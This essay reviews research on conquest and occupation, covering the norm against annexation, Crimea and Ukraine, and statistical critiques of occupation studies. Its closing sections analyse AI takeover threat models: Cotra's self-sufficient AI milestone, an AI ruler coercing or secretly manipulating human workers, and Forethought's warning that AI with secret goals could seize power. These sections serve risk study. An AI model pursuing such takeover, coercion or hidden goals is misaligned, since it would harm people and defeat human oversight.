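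The norm also had side effects. Mobutu did not expect a neighbour to annex Zaire, so he had little reason to build a good army. That helps to explain why Rwanda, Uganda and their Congolese allies could overthrow him so easily in 1997.

The norm against conquest is hard to separate from American power. The United States began to promote the norm only after finishing its own expansion, and has enforced it selectively. It tolerated Israel's seizures of territory in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974. President Ford was in Jakarta the day before Indonesia invaded East Timor, and he raised no objection. The UN Security Council condemned that invasion, but Indonesia stayed for twenty-four years.

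Nuclear weapons may have reduced conquest by keeping the great powers from fighting one another. Before 1945, conquests clustered around major wars, so the absence of a third world war would have cut the number of state deaths even without a new norm against conquest. But most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and their neighbours have not absorbed them either.

Land has also become less valuable compared with trade and skilled work, as Brooks argued. *Holding the World Together* (Schultz 2025) cites evidence that richer states and those less dependent on natural resources make fewer territorial claims. This explanation fits Kuwait, which was worth seizing because its wealth was mostly oil.

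All four conditions changed at around the same time, so the timing of the decline in conquest after 1945 can't show which of them caused it. The explanations still lead to different forecasts. If conquest declined because land lost its value, it should stay rare whatever the United States does, but if it declined because the United States enforced a rule against it, it could return once the United States loses interest in enforcing that rule.

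Two recent works complicate the case for the norm against conquest. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) argues that limits on conquest predate 1945 and finds them in nineteenth-century imperialism. According to Gleditsch's short review of Lemke's book, the norm seems to have protected unrecognized territories more than sovereign states. One would expect the opposite from a rule that states made to protect themselves.

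### Small seizures

Conquest of small areas continued. In a 2020 article, the political scientist Dan Altman argued that earlier researchers had overlooked many attempts to take parts of states. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped to avoid a war, a strategy called the *fait accompli*.

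Altman's data now cover 175 conquest attempts from 1918 to 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary of his book *Taking Territory*. A 2022 article in The Economist, which used his data, found that violent attempts fell from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none in recent years. Altman's evidence suggests that conquest did not end, but that large and violent conquest became rare.

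An example with invented numbers shows why an attacker might choose a small target. Suppose an island is worth 10 points to each side, and each would lose 30 in a war. The defender loses more by fighting than by giving up the island, so it may not fight. The attacker gains 10 points if there is no war and loses 30 if the defender fights and takes the island back, so the seizure is worth trying only if the chance of that loss is below 25 percent. A whole country is worth far more than 30 points to its own government, so that government will usually fight.

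Attackers often misjudge that chance. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, expecting Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain instead sent a fleet and retook the islands in June. The war, over a territory with some 1,800 inhabitants, killed about 900 people.

The land itself often seems not worth such risks. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that many seizures happen because officers want to advance their careers. The head of the Argentine navy pressed hard for the landing in the Falklands. If they are right, a decline in the value of land would do little to prevent small seizures.

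### Kuwait and Crimea

Iraq conquered Kuwait in about two days in August 1990 and announced its annexation within a week. The UN Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void. The United States then led a coalition of more than thirty countries that expelled the Iraqi army by the end of February 1991.

The reversal of Iraq's conquest of Kuwait is the norm's clearest success, but it is also the case where enforcement was most attractive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union did not protect it, and its army now threatened Saudi oilfields. Governments that cared only about oil would have had good reason to respond in much the same way. East Timor had no comparable value to outsiders, and nobody came to its defence.

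Crimea looks more like Altman's faits accomplis. In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled the country, Russian soldiers without insignia took over the Crimean parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March, after a hastily organized referendum. Hardly anyone died, and Ukraine did not try to retake it by force. But Crimea had over two million people, far more than a typical target, and The Economist calls its seizure the first large conquest since the late 1970s.

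The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. But Western sanctions were limited, and Russia has held Crimea for more than twelve years. The norm kept most governments from recognizing the annexation but did not reverse it. Fazal thinks the weak response probably encouraged Putin to go further.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an older kind of conquest, in which a large war came first and annexation followed. In September 2022 Putin claimed four more regions, including land that his army had never taken.

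Neither Fazal's norm nor Altman's pattern would have led anyone to expect this war. The norm did not deter Putin, though other governments reacted more strongly than in 2014. The General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to reject the annexations, and Western countries sent weapons and imposed much heavier sanctions. But no coalition went to war for Ukraine as one had for Kuwait, largely because nuclear weapons, which may have helped to prevent conquest during the Cold War, protected Russia.

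In November 2026 Russia was still demanding about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, that it had failed to capture in nearly five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026). That is about a tenth of the Donbas, which consists of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia's negotiators came to talks that month to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire.

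The United States has proposed several ways around the problem. In October it suggested a demilitarized zone in the Donbas, with eased sanctions for Russia and EU membership for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). It then proposed redrawing the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim to have captured both regions in full. President Zelensky told reporters that nobody had raised the plan before (The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026)). A Ukrainian source said that Ukraine had rejected it and would never recognize Russia's conquests "neither de facto nor de jure" (Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026)).

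In early December, European governments were still working on a format for talks. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees and the future of European security.

Fazal wrote in 2022 that the norm against conquest might suffer more lasting damage if the world accepted a limited conquest than if it rejected a larger one. A ceasefire that left Russian troops in place without recognizing the annexations would resemble the outcome in Crimea, while a treaty that ceded the land would be a bigger change.

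### Is conquest coming back?

In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Fazal argues that the norm against conquest is crumbling. If Russia keeps Ukrainian land, and especially if other governments recognize the transfer, she expects more powers to consider wars of conquest. She had already warned in her 2007 book that violent state death could become common again if the United States lost the power or the will to prevent it. Since then, Donald Trump has recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, and has talked of annexing Canada and Greenland.

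The legal scholar Monica Hakimi says that the ban on annexation became so well established that lawyers stopped paying attention to it as a separate rule (*Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Columbia Law School). Altman's book implies that conquest is not "returning", since small conquests never stopped.

Schultz is less alarmed. He estimates that 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and new disputes are very rare after two decades of peace. Only 24 pairs, or 7 percent, have a dispute that has involved military force in the past twenty years. Both governments gain from a settled border, because people know whose laws apply and trade can grow. Latin America kept its settled borders through the Second World War, while the world order was collapsing elsewhere.

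Judging by Schultz's figures, a general scramble for territory is unlikely, but the states in the 24 pairs still have reason to worry. Even the worst cases among them, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, might not lead to attempts at conquest elsewhere. Schultz points out that weaker American support for Ukraine does not mean the United States would let Venezuela take two thirds of Guyana.

### Success rates with annexations included

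About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later revived, according to Fazal, so roughly half stayed dead. Only 29 percent of the occupations Edelstein studied succeeded, but this doesn't necessarily mean conquest works better than occupation, because the two have different goals. When a state revives, an annexer has failed, but an occupier that planned to leave may have got what it wanted, as the United States did in Japan.

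Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 states died violently and 20 later revived, and that in 8 of those 20 the occupier had always meant to leave. The other 32 conquerors meant to stay, and 20 of them did, a success rate of 63 percent. Edelstein's 24 occupations, which would already include the 8, had 7 successes. Adding the 32 conquests would give 27 successes in 56 cases, raising the overall success rate from 29 to 48 percent.

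But many of the states that never revived were poor examples of foreign rule. Hanover became part of a united Germany, and the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies became part of a united Italy, each joining people who largely shared its culture. If 10 of the 20 lasting conquests in the example were of this kind, leaving them out would reduce the combined rate to 37 percent.

The number of successful conquests also depends on when they are counted. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and still held them in 1985, so a researcher that year would have recorded three successes. All three states were independent again by the end of 1991. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a state revives, and invaders have trouble judging beforehand how strong that resistance will be. Edelstein's standard for success is also stricter than keeping the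 territory, because it takes the cost into account.

In the fourteen insurgencies from the RAND list, China and Morocco were the only foreign powers that kept their territory. Both had annexed it or claimed it as their own, as had Ethiopia and Indonesia, which lost theirs. France and Portugal also lost, although France treated Algeria as part of France and Portugal called its colonies provinces, so a determination to stay was not enough. China, Morocco, Ethiopia and Indonesia were also ruling neighboring territory, where they could send soldiers and settlers far more easily than France or Portugal could.

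## How far the statistics can be trusted

Governments choose which countries to occupy for their own reasons, not at random. Researchers then decide which cases to count and which ones succeeded. Each of these choices can create a misleading appearance of cause and effect.

### Which occupations are on the list

Edelstein leaves out at least a dozen wartime German and Japanese occupations, including those of Norway, Greece and Burma. Counting a dozen of them as failures would cut his success rate from 29 to 19 percent. But Allied armies ended most of these occupations, so they are weak evidence on whether impatience makes occupiers fail.

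Leaving out Soviet control of Eastern Europe is a bigger problem, because the decision to omit these cases depends partly on their outcome. Edelstein counts eastern Austria, which the Soviet Union left in 1955, as a failure, but omits East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which the Soviets controlled until 1989. If North Korea was a success because it stayed in the communist bloc, these six were too, and it is hard to argue that most of their people feared the West more than they feared Moscow.

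Edelstein also excludes occupations meant only to secure a debt, such as Germany's in France until 1873, and caretaker occupations that held territory until a settlement, such as Britain's after the Second World War in Eritrea, Somalia and the Libyan regions of Tripolitania and Cyrenaica. These five look like fairly cheap successes, and none depended on a shared enemy.

| Cases added to Edelstein's list | Successes overall | With a shared outside threat | Without one |
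|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 24 (29%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Twelve wartime German and Japanese occupations | 7 of 36 (19%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| Six Soviet-controlled countries | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 7 | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Five debt and caretaker occupations | 12 of 29 (41%) | 6 of 7 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| The Soviet, debt and caretaker cases together | 18 of 35 (51%) | 6 of 7 | 12 of 28 (43%) |

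Occupations with a shared threat do better in every row. But the bottom row suggests that an occupier can often succeed without such a threat if it wants very little or is willing to use force for decades.

Excluding United Nations missions affects the result less. The UN governed eastern Slavonia from 1996 to 1998 before returning it to Croatia, and East Timor from 1999 until its independence in 2002. Counting both as successes would raise the success rate to 35 percent, but Edelstein has a good reason to exclude them, since a conqueror can't expect the welcome that UN missions often get.

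### Seven cases from one war

Edelstein ran no significance test because he had so few cases, but Fisher's exact test works with small numbers. If the twenty-four outcomes were written on cards, seven of them marked "success", and seven cards were dealt at random to the occupations with a shared threat, there would be 346,104 possible hands. Of these, 119 contain exactly six successes (seven ways to leave one success out, times seventeen other cards to replace it), and one contains all seven. The chance of at least six successes is therefore 120/346,104, or about 0.00035.

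That calculation assumes that the occupations were independent of one another, like coin tosses. But all seven occupations with a shared threat came out of the Second World War and began between 1943 and 1945. The United States took part in six of them, and the Soviet Union ran the seventh. The American economy, the Cold War and the complete defeat of Germany and Japan affected most of the seven.

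A rule that predicted success for every occupation that began in those years, regardless of threat, would do almost as well. Six of those eight succeeded, compared with one of the other sixteen, and the exact test gives a probability of 0.0013. Only one of the eight, eastern Austria, had no shared outside threat. It failed, as Edelstein would expect, but the test on these eight cases gives a probability of 0.25, the lowest that any result for eastern Austria could have given. The other sixteen can't be used to test whether a shared threat matters, because none of them had one.

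One can also count wars instead of occupations. The twenty-four cases came out of about twelve separate wars or crises, and only two of these, the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, were followed by mostly successful occupations. If threats made no difference, the one war that produced shared threats would still be one of those two about 17 percent of the time. This count is too harsh on Edelstein, because it treats the occupations of Italy and Japan as one event even though the two countries were very different. A fair probability lies between 0.00035 and 0.17, and twenty-four cases are too few to narrow that range much.

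Lists of regime changes have a milder version of the same problem. The three Baltic governments that Stalin forced out in 1940, for example, were hardly independent cases. If *n* cases come in groups of size *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *r*, the cases carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With Downes's 120 cases, and invented values of 4 for *m* and 0.5 for *r*, that comes to 48. About a third of the 120 cases led to civil war. The 95 percent confidence interval around that share would run from 25 to 42 percent with 120 independent cases, and from 20 to 47 percent with 48.

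### Relabelling the disputed cases

Edelstein calls his own labels "inherently subjective", and a case can be made for relabelling three of the occupations as successes. The United States got a base in Asia from the Philippines. South Korea became a vital American ally, although it took the Korean War to cement the alliance. Britain kept its position near the Suez Canal for nearly thirty years by holding Palestine, though few people would call its departure a success. Relabelling all three raises the success rate to 10 of 24, or 42 percent. Occupations with a shared threat would then have succeeded seven times out of seven, and the others three times out of seventeen. The exact test happens to give the same probability as before, 0.00035.

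A stricter judge might not count the Ryukyus, where the occupation lasted twenty-seven years, or western Austria, which became neutral, as successes. That would lower the success rate to 5 of 24, or 21 percent. Four of the seven occupations with a shared threat would then be successes, against one of the seventeen without, and the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance would rise to 0.014. The success rate therefore depends heavily on a few judgements, much more than the association with threat does.

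The labels for threat are a bigger worry, because Edelstein assigned them knowing how each occupation had ended. He codes South Korea as sharing an outside threat because many of its politicians feared communism, although the public was more sceptical. This label weakens his result, since the occupation only partly succeeded. But he codes the threat in Cambodia as internal, even though the government Vietnam installed shared Vietnam's fear of the foreign-backed Khmer Rouge forces on the Thai border. If the fears of friendly politicians are enough to establish a shared threat in South Korea, they should arguably be enough in Cambodia. Changing Cambodia's label would give six successes in eight occupations with a shared threat and one in sixteen without.

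The usual remedy is to have several people assign the labels independently, using only documents from the first year of each occupation and without knowing what happened later. This would be difficult for Japan, whose outcome is well known, but practical for Ili or the Saar.

### Do interveners pick countries already in trouble?

Zaire's army was falling apart before Rwanda invaded in 1996, so the country might have had a civil war anyway. Interveners may prefer weak governments because they are easier to topple, and rebellions can attract interveners who want to influence the result. But a cautious government may avoid countries where it expects a long war, which would make regime change look safer than it is.

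Downes used matching to deal with this, including genetic matching in parts of his analysis. In genetic matching, a computer tries many ways of weighting the countries' characteristics and keeps the one that makes the countries that had a regime change most similar to those that didn't. He still concludes that regime change itself raises the risk of civil war.

Matching can only balance recorded characteristics, and no data set measures how close an army is to splitting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries with a badly divided army have a 50 percent chance of civil war within ten years and others have a 10 percent chance. Suppose too that civil war follows 33 percent of regime changes and occurs in 15 percent of the matched cases. Divided armies would explain the whole gap only if 58 percent of the target countries had one, compared with 12.5 percent of the matched countries. A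 hidden difference that large is unlikely after careful matching, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the gap.

Downes therefore also compared successful regime changes with failed attempts. Interveners chose the target countries in both groups, so whatever attracts interveners should be present in both. If trouble in the target country, rather than regime change, caused civil war, then civil war should be about as common after failed attempts as after successful ones. Downes's conclusion holds in this comparison too.

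But interveners don't succeed at random. O'Rourke found that covert American attempts did best against weak states, so the governments that survived were probably sturdier and less likely to face a civil war in any case. That would make regime change look more dangerous than it is. A bias in the opposite direction is also likely, because many failed attempts consisted of arming rebels, which can start a civil war even if the government never falls. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Downes's conclusion is still somewhat more credible because matching and the comparison with failed attempts both support it and have different weaknesses.

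### The line across occupied France

A natural experiment avoids these problems if something close to chance decided which places received a policy. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, thought they had found one in France. From 1940 a demarcation line separated the zone that Germany governed directly from the zone it left to Vichy. If the line's exact path was arbitrary, communes (the smallest units of French local government) just on either side of it should have differed only in who governed them. A sudden difference in resistance at the line would then be an effect of the type of government.

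Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side of the demarcation line in wartime France. They argued that Germany had co-opted some French political groups by giving them authority. Those groups were less likely to resist, while violence was greater in regions where the excluded groups were strong. If they were right, an occupier could reduce resistance by handing power to local people, even if nationalists objected.

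Kocher and Monteiro (2016) answered in *Lines of Demarcation* that the line followed the railways. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler discussed terms with his generals Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl. Jodl drew the line on a map to keep two routes under German control, one across central France from Belfort to Nantes and the other from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Germany needed them to move troops and supplies, and for the same reason the Resistance wanted to cut them. At least two thirds of the sabotage in the study was aimed at railways. Only 17 percent of communes in the four departments studied had a double-track line, but those communes had 78 percent of the sabotage.

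Kocher and Monteiro repeated the comparison using Ferwerda and Miller's own counts of sabotage. These are the average numbers of attacks per commune within ten kilometres of the line, leaving out communes that the line crossed:

| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Communes with a double-track railway | 2.81 (53 communes) | 2.61 (18 communes) |
| Communes without one | 0.12 (106 communes) | 0.09 (131 communes) |
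| All communes | 1.02 (159 communes) | 0.40 (149 communes) |

The German side had more than twice as many attacks per commune as the Vichy side, but hardly any more among communes with railways. A third of the communes on the German side had a double-track railway, compared with an eighth on the Vichy side. If a third of the Vichy communes had also had one, the Vichy side would have averaged about 0.93 attacks per commune instead of 0.40. Railways therefore account for roughly six sevenths of the gap.

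The comparison of railway communes doesn't prove that Vichy rule made no difference, because it covers only 71 communes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the zones runs from about two fewer attacks per commune on the German side to about two and a half more. In Kocher and Monteiro's own data, among the railway communes nearest the line, the 16 on the German side had 24 sabotage attacks before D-Day and the 11 on the Vichy side had 2. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance, and communes without a railway showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

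The timing of the attacks also makes their location weak evidence of which government drove the saboteurs to resist. Germany dismantled the line in early 1943, after which a saboteur who lived on the Vichy side could cross a few kilometres of countryside to reach a railway on the other side. Only 32 of the 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates happened before then. More than half of the events came after the D-Day landings of June 1944, when the Allies were helping to coordinate attacks on the railways.

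### The reply and what remained of the experiment

Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015. By Kocher and Monteiro's account, they accepted that the route through Bordeaux was a railway but suggested that the one across central France might have been a road. They also argued that local commanders and later negotiations had shifted the line for many small reasons. Kocher and Monteiro agree that such shifts happened, but the shifts cited in the reply left the strategic railways on the same side as before. They add that the cause hardly matters, because even if the line had ended up beside the railways by accident, the two sides would still have had different numbers of targets.

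The reply also included a new analysis that allowed for the length of railway track in each commune, counting double track twice, and found more railway sabotage on the German side. Kocher and Monteiro object that counting double track twice was arbitrary, because a main line from Germany to the Atlantic was worth far more than two branch lines between small towns. The new analysis also covered only railway sabotage, while the original had covered all sabotage. When the reply measured attacks per kilometre of multiple-track railway, it found no significant difference between the zones.

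On the timing, Ferwerda and Miller answered that Resistance groups were local and that their organization still differed between the zones after 1942. They also noted that a list of Allied railway targets named only two communes in their sample. According to Kocher and Monteiro, that list belonged to a separate plan for wrecking hoists and turntables in railway depots, and the much larger plan for cutting the lines left the exact spots to the saboteurs. They accept that most resisters joined near home, but that could easily include a railway a few kilometres away.

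Ferwerda and Miller also had to leave out every commune the line crossed, because records gave only the commune where an attack happened. By the critics' count, this removed 106 of the 119 communes within two and a half kilometres of the line. As a result, the study mostly compared places several kilometres apart, though its method depends on comparing close neighbours.

The critics have the stronger case. The original comparison can't show that Vichy rule reduced resistance, although the theory of co-optation may still be right. *Lines of Demarcation* argues more generally that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it. By that standard, the study of bombing and rounded security scores in Vietnam is much more reliable, because its researchers knew exactly how the computer had rounded each score.

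Northern Italy offers a better border for testing direct rule. From 1943 Germany governed some provinces itself and left the rest to Mussolini's fascist government. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique 2021) compares municipalities on both sides of the border between them. Much of that border divided places that had been similar before the war, and Cannella and colleagues stress that it was never a defensive position or a front line. The side under direct German rule suffered harsher persecution and more violence, and after the war it gave more support to radical opposition on both the left and the right. This fits the idea that direct rule provokes more opposition, but the harsher repression could have had the same effect under either government.

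The French line can still help answer other questions. *Demarcation Line, Dividing Ties*, by Lacroix, Chauvet and François, studies whether the line affected cooperation between municipalities after the war. The paper holds constant the characteristics of each municipality and each pair of municipalities, which removes part of the problem that the railways created for the study of sabotage.

### Which findings survive, and what would test the rest

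The success rate of Edelstein's twenty-four occupations stays between 21 and 42 percent when cases are relabelled, so it is safe to say that most did not fully succeed. That rate is a much less reliable guide to occupiers who want only a debt paid or who are willing to stay by force. The association between shared threats and success also holds after relabelling, but it mainly describes the 1940s.

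Comparing people within a single occupation would be a better test of whether the threat was the cause. The American authorities in Germany regularly surveyed public opinion from 1945 to 1949, including in Berlin. Researchers could use those surveys to check whether support for the occupation rose in the same places and months as fear of the Soviet Union. If support rose before fear did, the threat probably mattered less than Edelstein thinks.

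The link between regime change and civil war is better supported, because it comes from far more cases across two centuries. Its size is uncertain, and so is Downes's claim that replacing only the leader is the most dangerous approach, which Peic and Reiter's results contradict. Part of that disagreement could be settled without new archival research, because Downes (2021) made the data public in *Replication Data and Supplemental Materials for Catastrophic Success*. Anyone can rerun the analysis with Peic and Reiter's five-year window and their shorter period.

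A stronger test would compare attempts that succeeded or failed by luck. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did this for assassinations. They compared leaders who died with leaders who narrowly survived, and found that autocracies were more likely to become democratic after the leader's death. A similar study of regime change could include attempts that failed because of bad weather or a missed target. It would have few cases, but it would avoid most of the bias that comes from comparing weak governments with sturdy ones.

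For France, the best evidence may be in the military archives at Vincennes, which hold about 600,000 files on members of the Resistance. Researchers could use them to study where resisters lived and when they joined, rather than where bombs went off. Ferwerda and Miller's explanation would gain the support it now lacks if people just inside the German zone joined in greater numbers than people just across the line in 1941 and 1942, while guards still controlled it, and if the same was true in villages far from any main railway.

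## Which findings depend on an occupier's need for labour, legitimacy and an exit

Every occupier in these studies lacked something it needed to rule. Germany had too few police to run France alone, and American soldiers in Vietnam rarely knew which villagers were insurgents. Many of the findings describe what happens when occupiers have to get what they lack from people who want them to leave, and those findings might not apply to an occupier with different needs.

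Five needs come up repeatedly. An occupier may want local *labour*, including the work of officials and taxpayers, and local *information* about who is resisting. It may want *consent*, meaning that people obey even when nobody is watching. It needs the *public at home*, or at least the elite there, to keep paying for the occupation. Every occupier in Edelstein's study also wanted an *exit*, which usually required a friendly government that could survive without foreign troops.

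| Finding | Argued by | Need behind it | If the need disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations rarely succeed without a shared outside threat | Edelstein | Home public, exit, consent | Impatience would no longer end the occupation, though resentment might grow |
| A believable promise to leave reduces resistance | Edelstein | Exit, consent | A ruler who meant to stay could not make the promise |
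| Imposed rulers are caught between patron and public | Downes | Exit | The problem would go away if the conqueror governed directly |
| Soldiers from a scattered army become rebels | Downes | None | No change |
| Imposed democracy lasts mainly in rich, homogeneous countries | Monten and Downes | Exit | No change, but the ruler would not care |
| Fair and effective rule reduces resistance | Hechter | Consent | No change, but the ruler would have less reason to govern well |
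| A ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial country | Liberman | Labour | The workforce would have little left to offer |
| Empires depend on collaborators | Robinson | Labour, information | Collaborators would lose their bargaining power |
| Civilians inform mainly where one side can protect them | Kalyvas | Information | Their silence would no longer protect insurgents |
| Mechanized armies do worse against insurgents | Lyall and Wilson | Information | The disadvantage should disappear |
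| Great powers give up small wars | Mack | Home public | Insurgents could not win just by holding out |
| Insurgents with sanctuary abroad last longer | Salehyan | None | No change while some territory stays out of the ruler's reach |

Occupiers usually want consent because willing people work harder, give more information and need fewer guards. An occupier that could get labour and information without consent would lose most of its reason to govern fairly, even if Hechter is right about the effects of fair government.

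### Removing one need at a time

In most of these wars, the occupier lost by going home, which a ruler with no home to return to could not do. The foreign power gave up the territory in twelve of the fourteen insurgencies on the RAND list, but in eleven of those twelve its army could still fight when it left. The exception is Eritrea, where insurgents defeated the Ethiopian army outright in 1991. Edelstein's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a ruler who can't leave would fare. Better comparisons are China, which still rules Tibet, and the Soviet Union, which controlled Eastern Europe for more than four decades.

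The population would be worse off if the occupier did not need its labour. An occupier that depends on its subjects' work has to keep most of them alive and fed, however much it dislikes them. Hechter's comparison of the Irish and Ukrainian famines suggests how governments may behave when they think they do not need a people to prosper. In Cyrenaica, Italy wanted the land more than the people's work, so it lost little by interning much of the population to crush the revolt.

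Some resistance doesn't depend on the ruler's needs. Soldiers who leave with their guns can fight a ruler who needs nothing from them, and mountains or a foreign border protect them just as well. But their attacks would achieve less against a ruler who didn't rely on taxpayers and had no voters who might tire of the fighting.

### Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI

An AI system that had seized power might have few of an occupier's needs or nearly all of them, depending on how much work machines could do by then. Cotra proposed a way to think about this in January 2026, when she was looking for a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define so differently that they can't agree whether it already exists.

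Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair power lines and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

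Self-sufficiency depends on what companies have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI that knew how to run every power station through robots would still depend on people if they were doing that work when it took over. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what has been built would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate whatever they could. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

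Cotra works on whether AI systems could take over the world. They would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly take over earlier and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret.

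Research on occupation is most relevant to that intermediate period. Cotra expects the period to be confusing, with many robots at work, people still doing scattered jobs, and nobody sure how replaceable those people are. An AI ruler and its human workers might both misjudge how much damage a strike would do.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

Cotra and Lee disagree about when that period would end. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

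Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere, but six years later they had not. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, he would expect another ten to twenty years to pass before there were 100 million cheap, durable ones. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

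They also discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI on those jobs first, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

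Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people. They would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and people would do the rest. Lee agreed that such a society could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Someone has to be in Chile to work on a mine there, and someone has to be near every telephone pole or crawl space that a robot can't reach. He also doubted that people would put up with it, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

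Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to work out the number and track it as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running.

A rough calculation supports her concern. The world has between 5 and 6 billion adults. If only one in 100,000 would willingly work for an AI ruler (an invented figure), that would still be more than 50,000 people. A ruler that needed a thousand workers would not need anyone else's consent. Even 30 million workers would be only about 0.5 percent of the world's adults, although other people would have to feed and house them.

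So an AI ruler's main difficulty might be finding people with the right skills in the right places. Russia has had this trouble at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which is short of experienced operators. Cotra's earpieces would help only if the AI knew enough to tell the wearers what to do.

### What robot production suggests so far

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 21,000 in the first half of 2026.

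The actual figure was close to that. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments in those six months and another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. This is weak evidence for Cotra. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) reports that this has begun to change.

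If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Whether a few million a year would be enough depends on how long each robot lasts. Suppose 30 million humanoids replace 30 million people. If a robot lasts five years, factories must make 6 million a year to keep that many working. If it lasts one year, they must make 30 million, and if it wears out in a week, as Lee fears, more than 1.5 billion. A robot that worked day and night might replace several people, so these figures could be too high. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers run the expansion and do not consider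 that robots might build more robots.

On these numbers, an AI that seized power in the next few years would probably need a great many people at first, unless it found a quicker way to replace them than building humanoid robots. Cotra takes that possibility seriously. A very capable AI might direct laboratory work that produced tiny self-copying machines, though Lee thinks such technology could take decades.

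### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that AI could remove a long-standing limit on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse. AI systems that did the same jobs could be completely loyal to one person. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup.

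People have refused to cooperate before, as the Paris police did in August 1944 and Portuguese officers did in 1974. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, gives the example of Ghana in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Its military rulers handed back power after so many parts of society stopped cooperating that the rulers could not run the country. Davidson says that with sufficiently powerful AI, they might have replaced the people who refused.

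Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power. But it warns that if these people relied on AI systems that had secret goals of their own, those systems might later take power from them. An AI that did this would inherit an army and a civil service already made up of machines.

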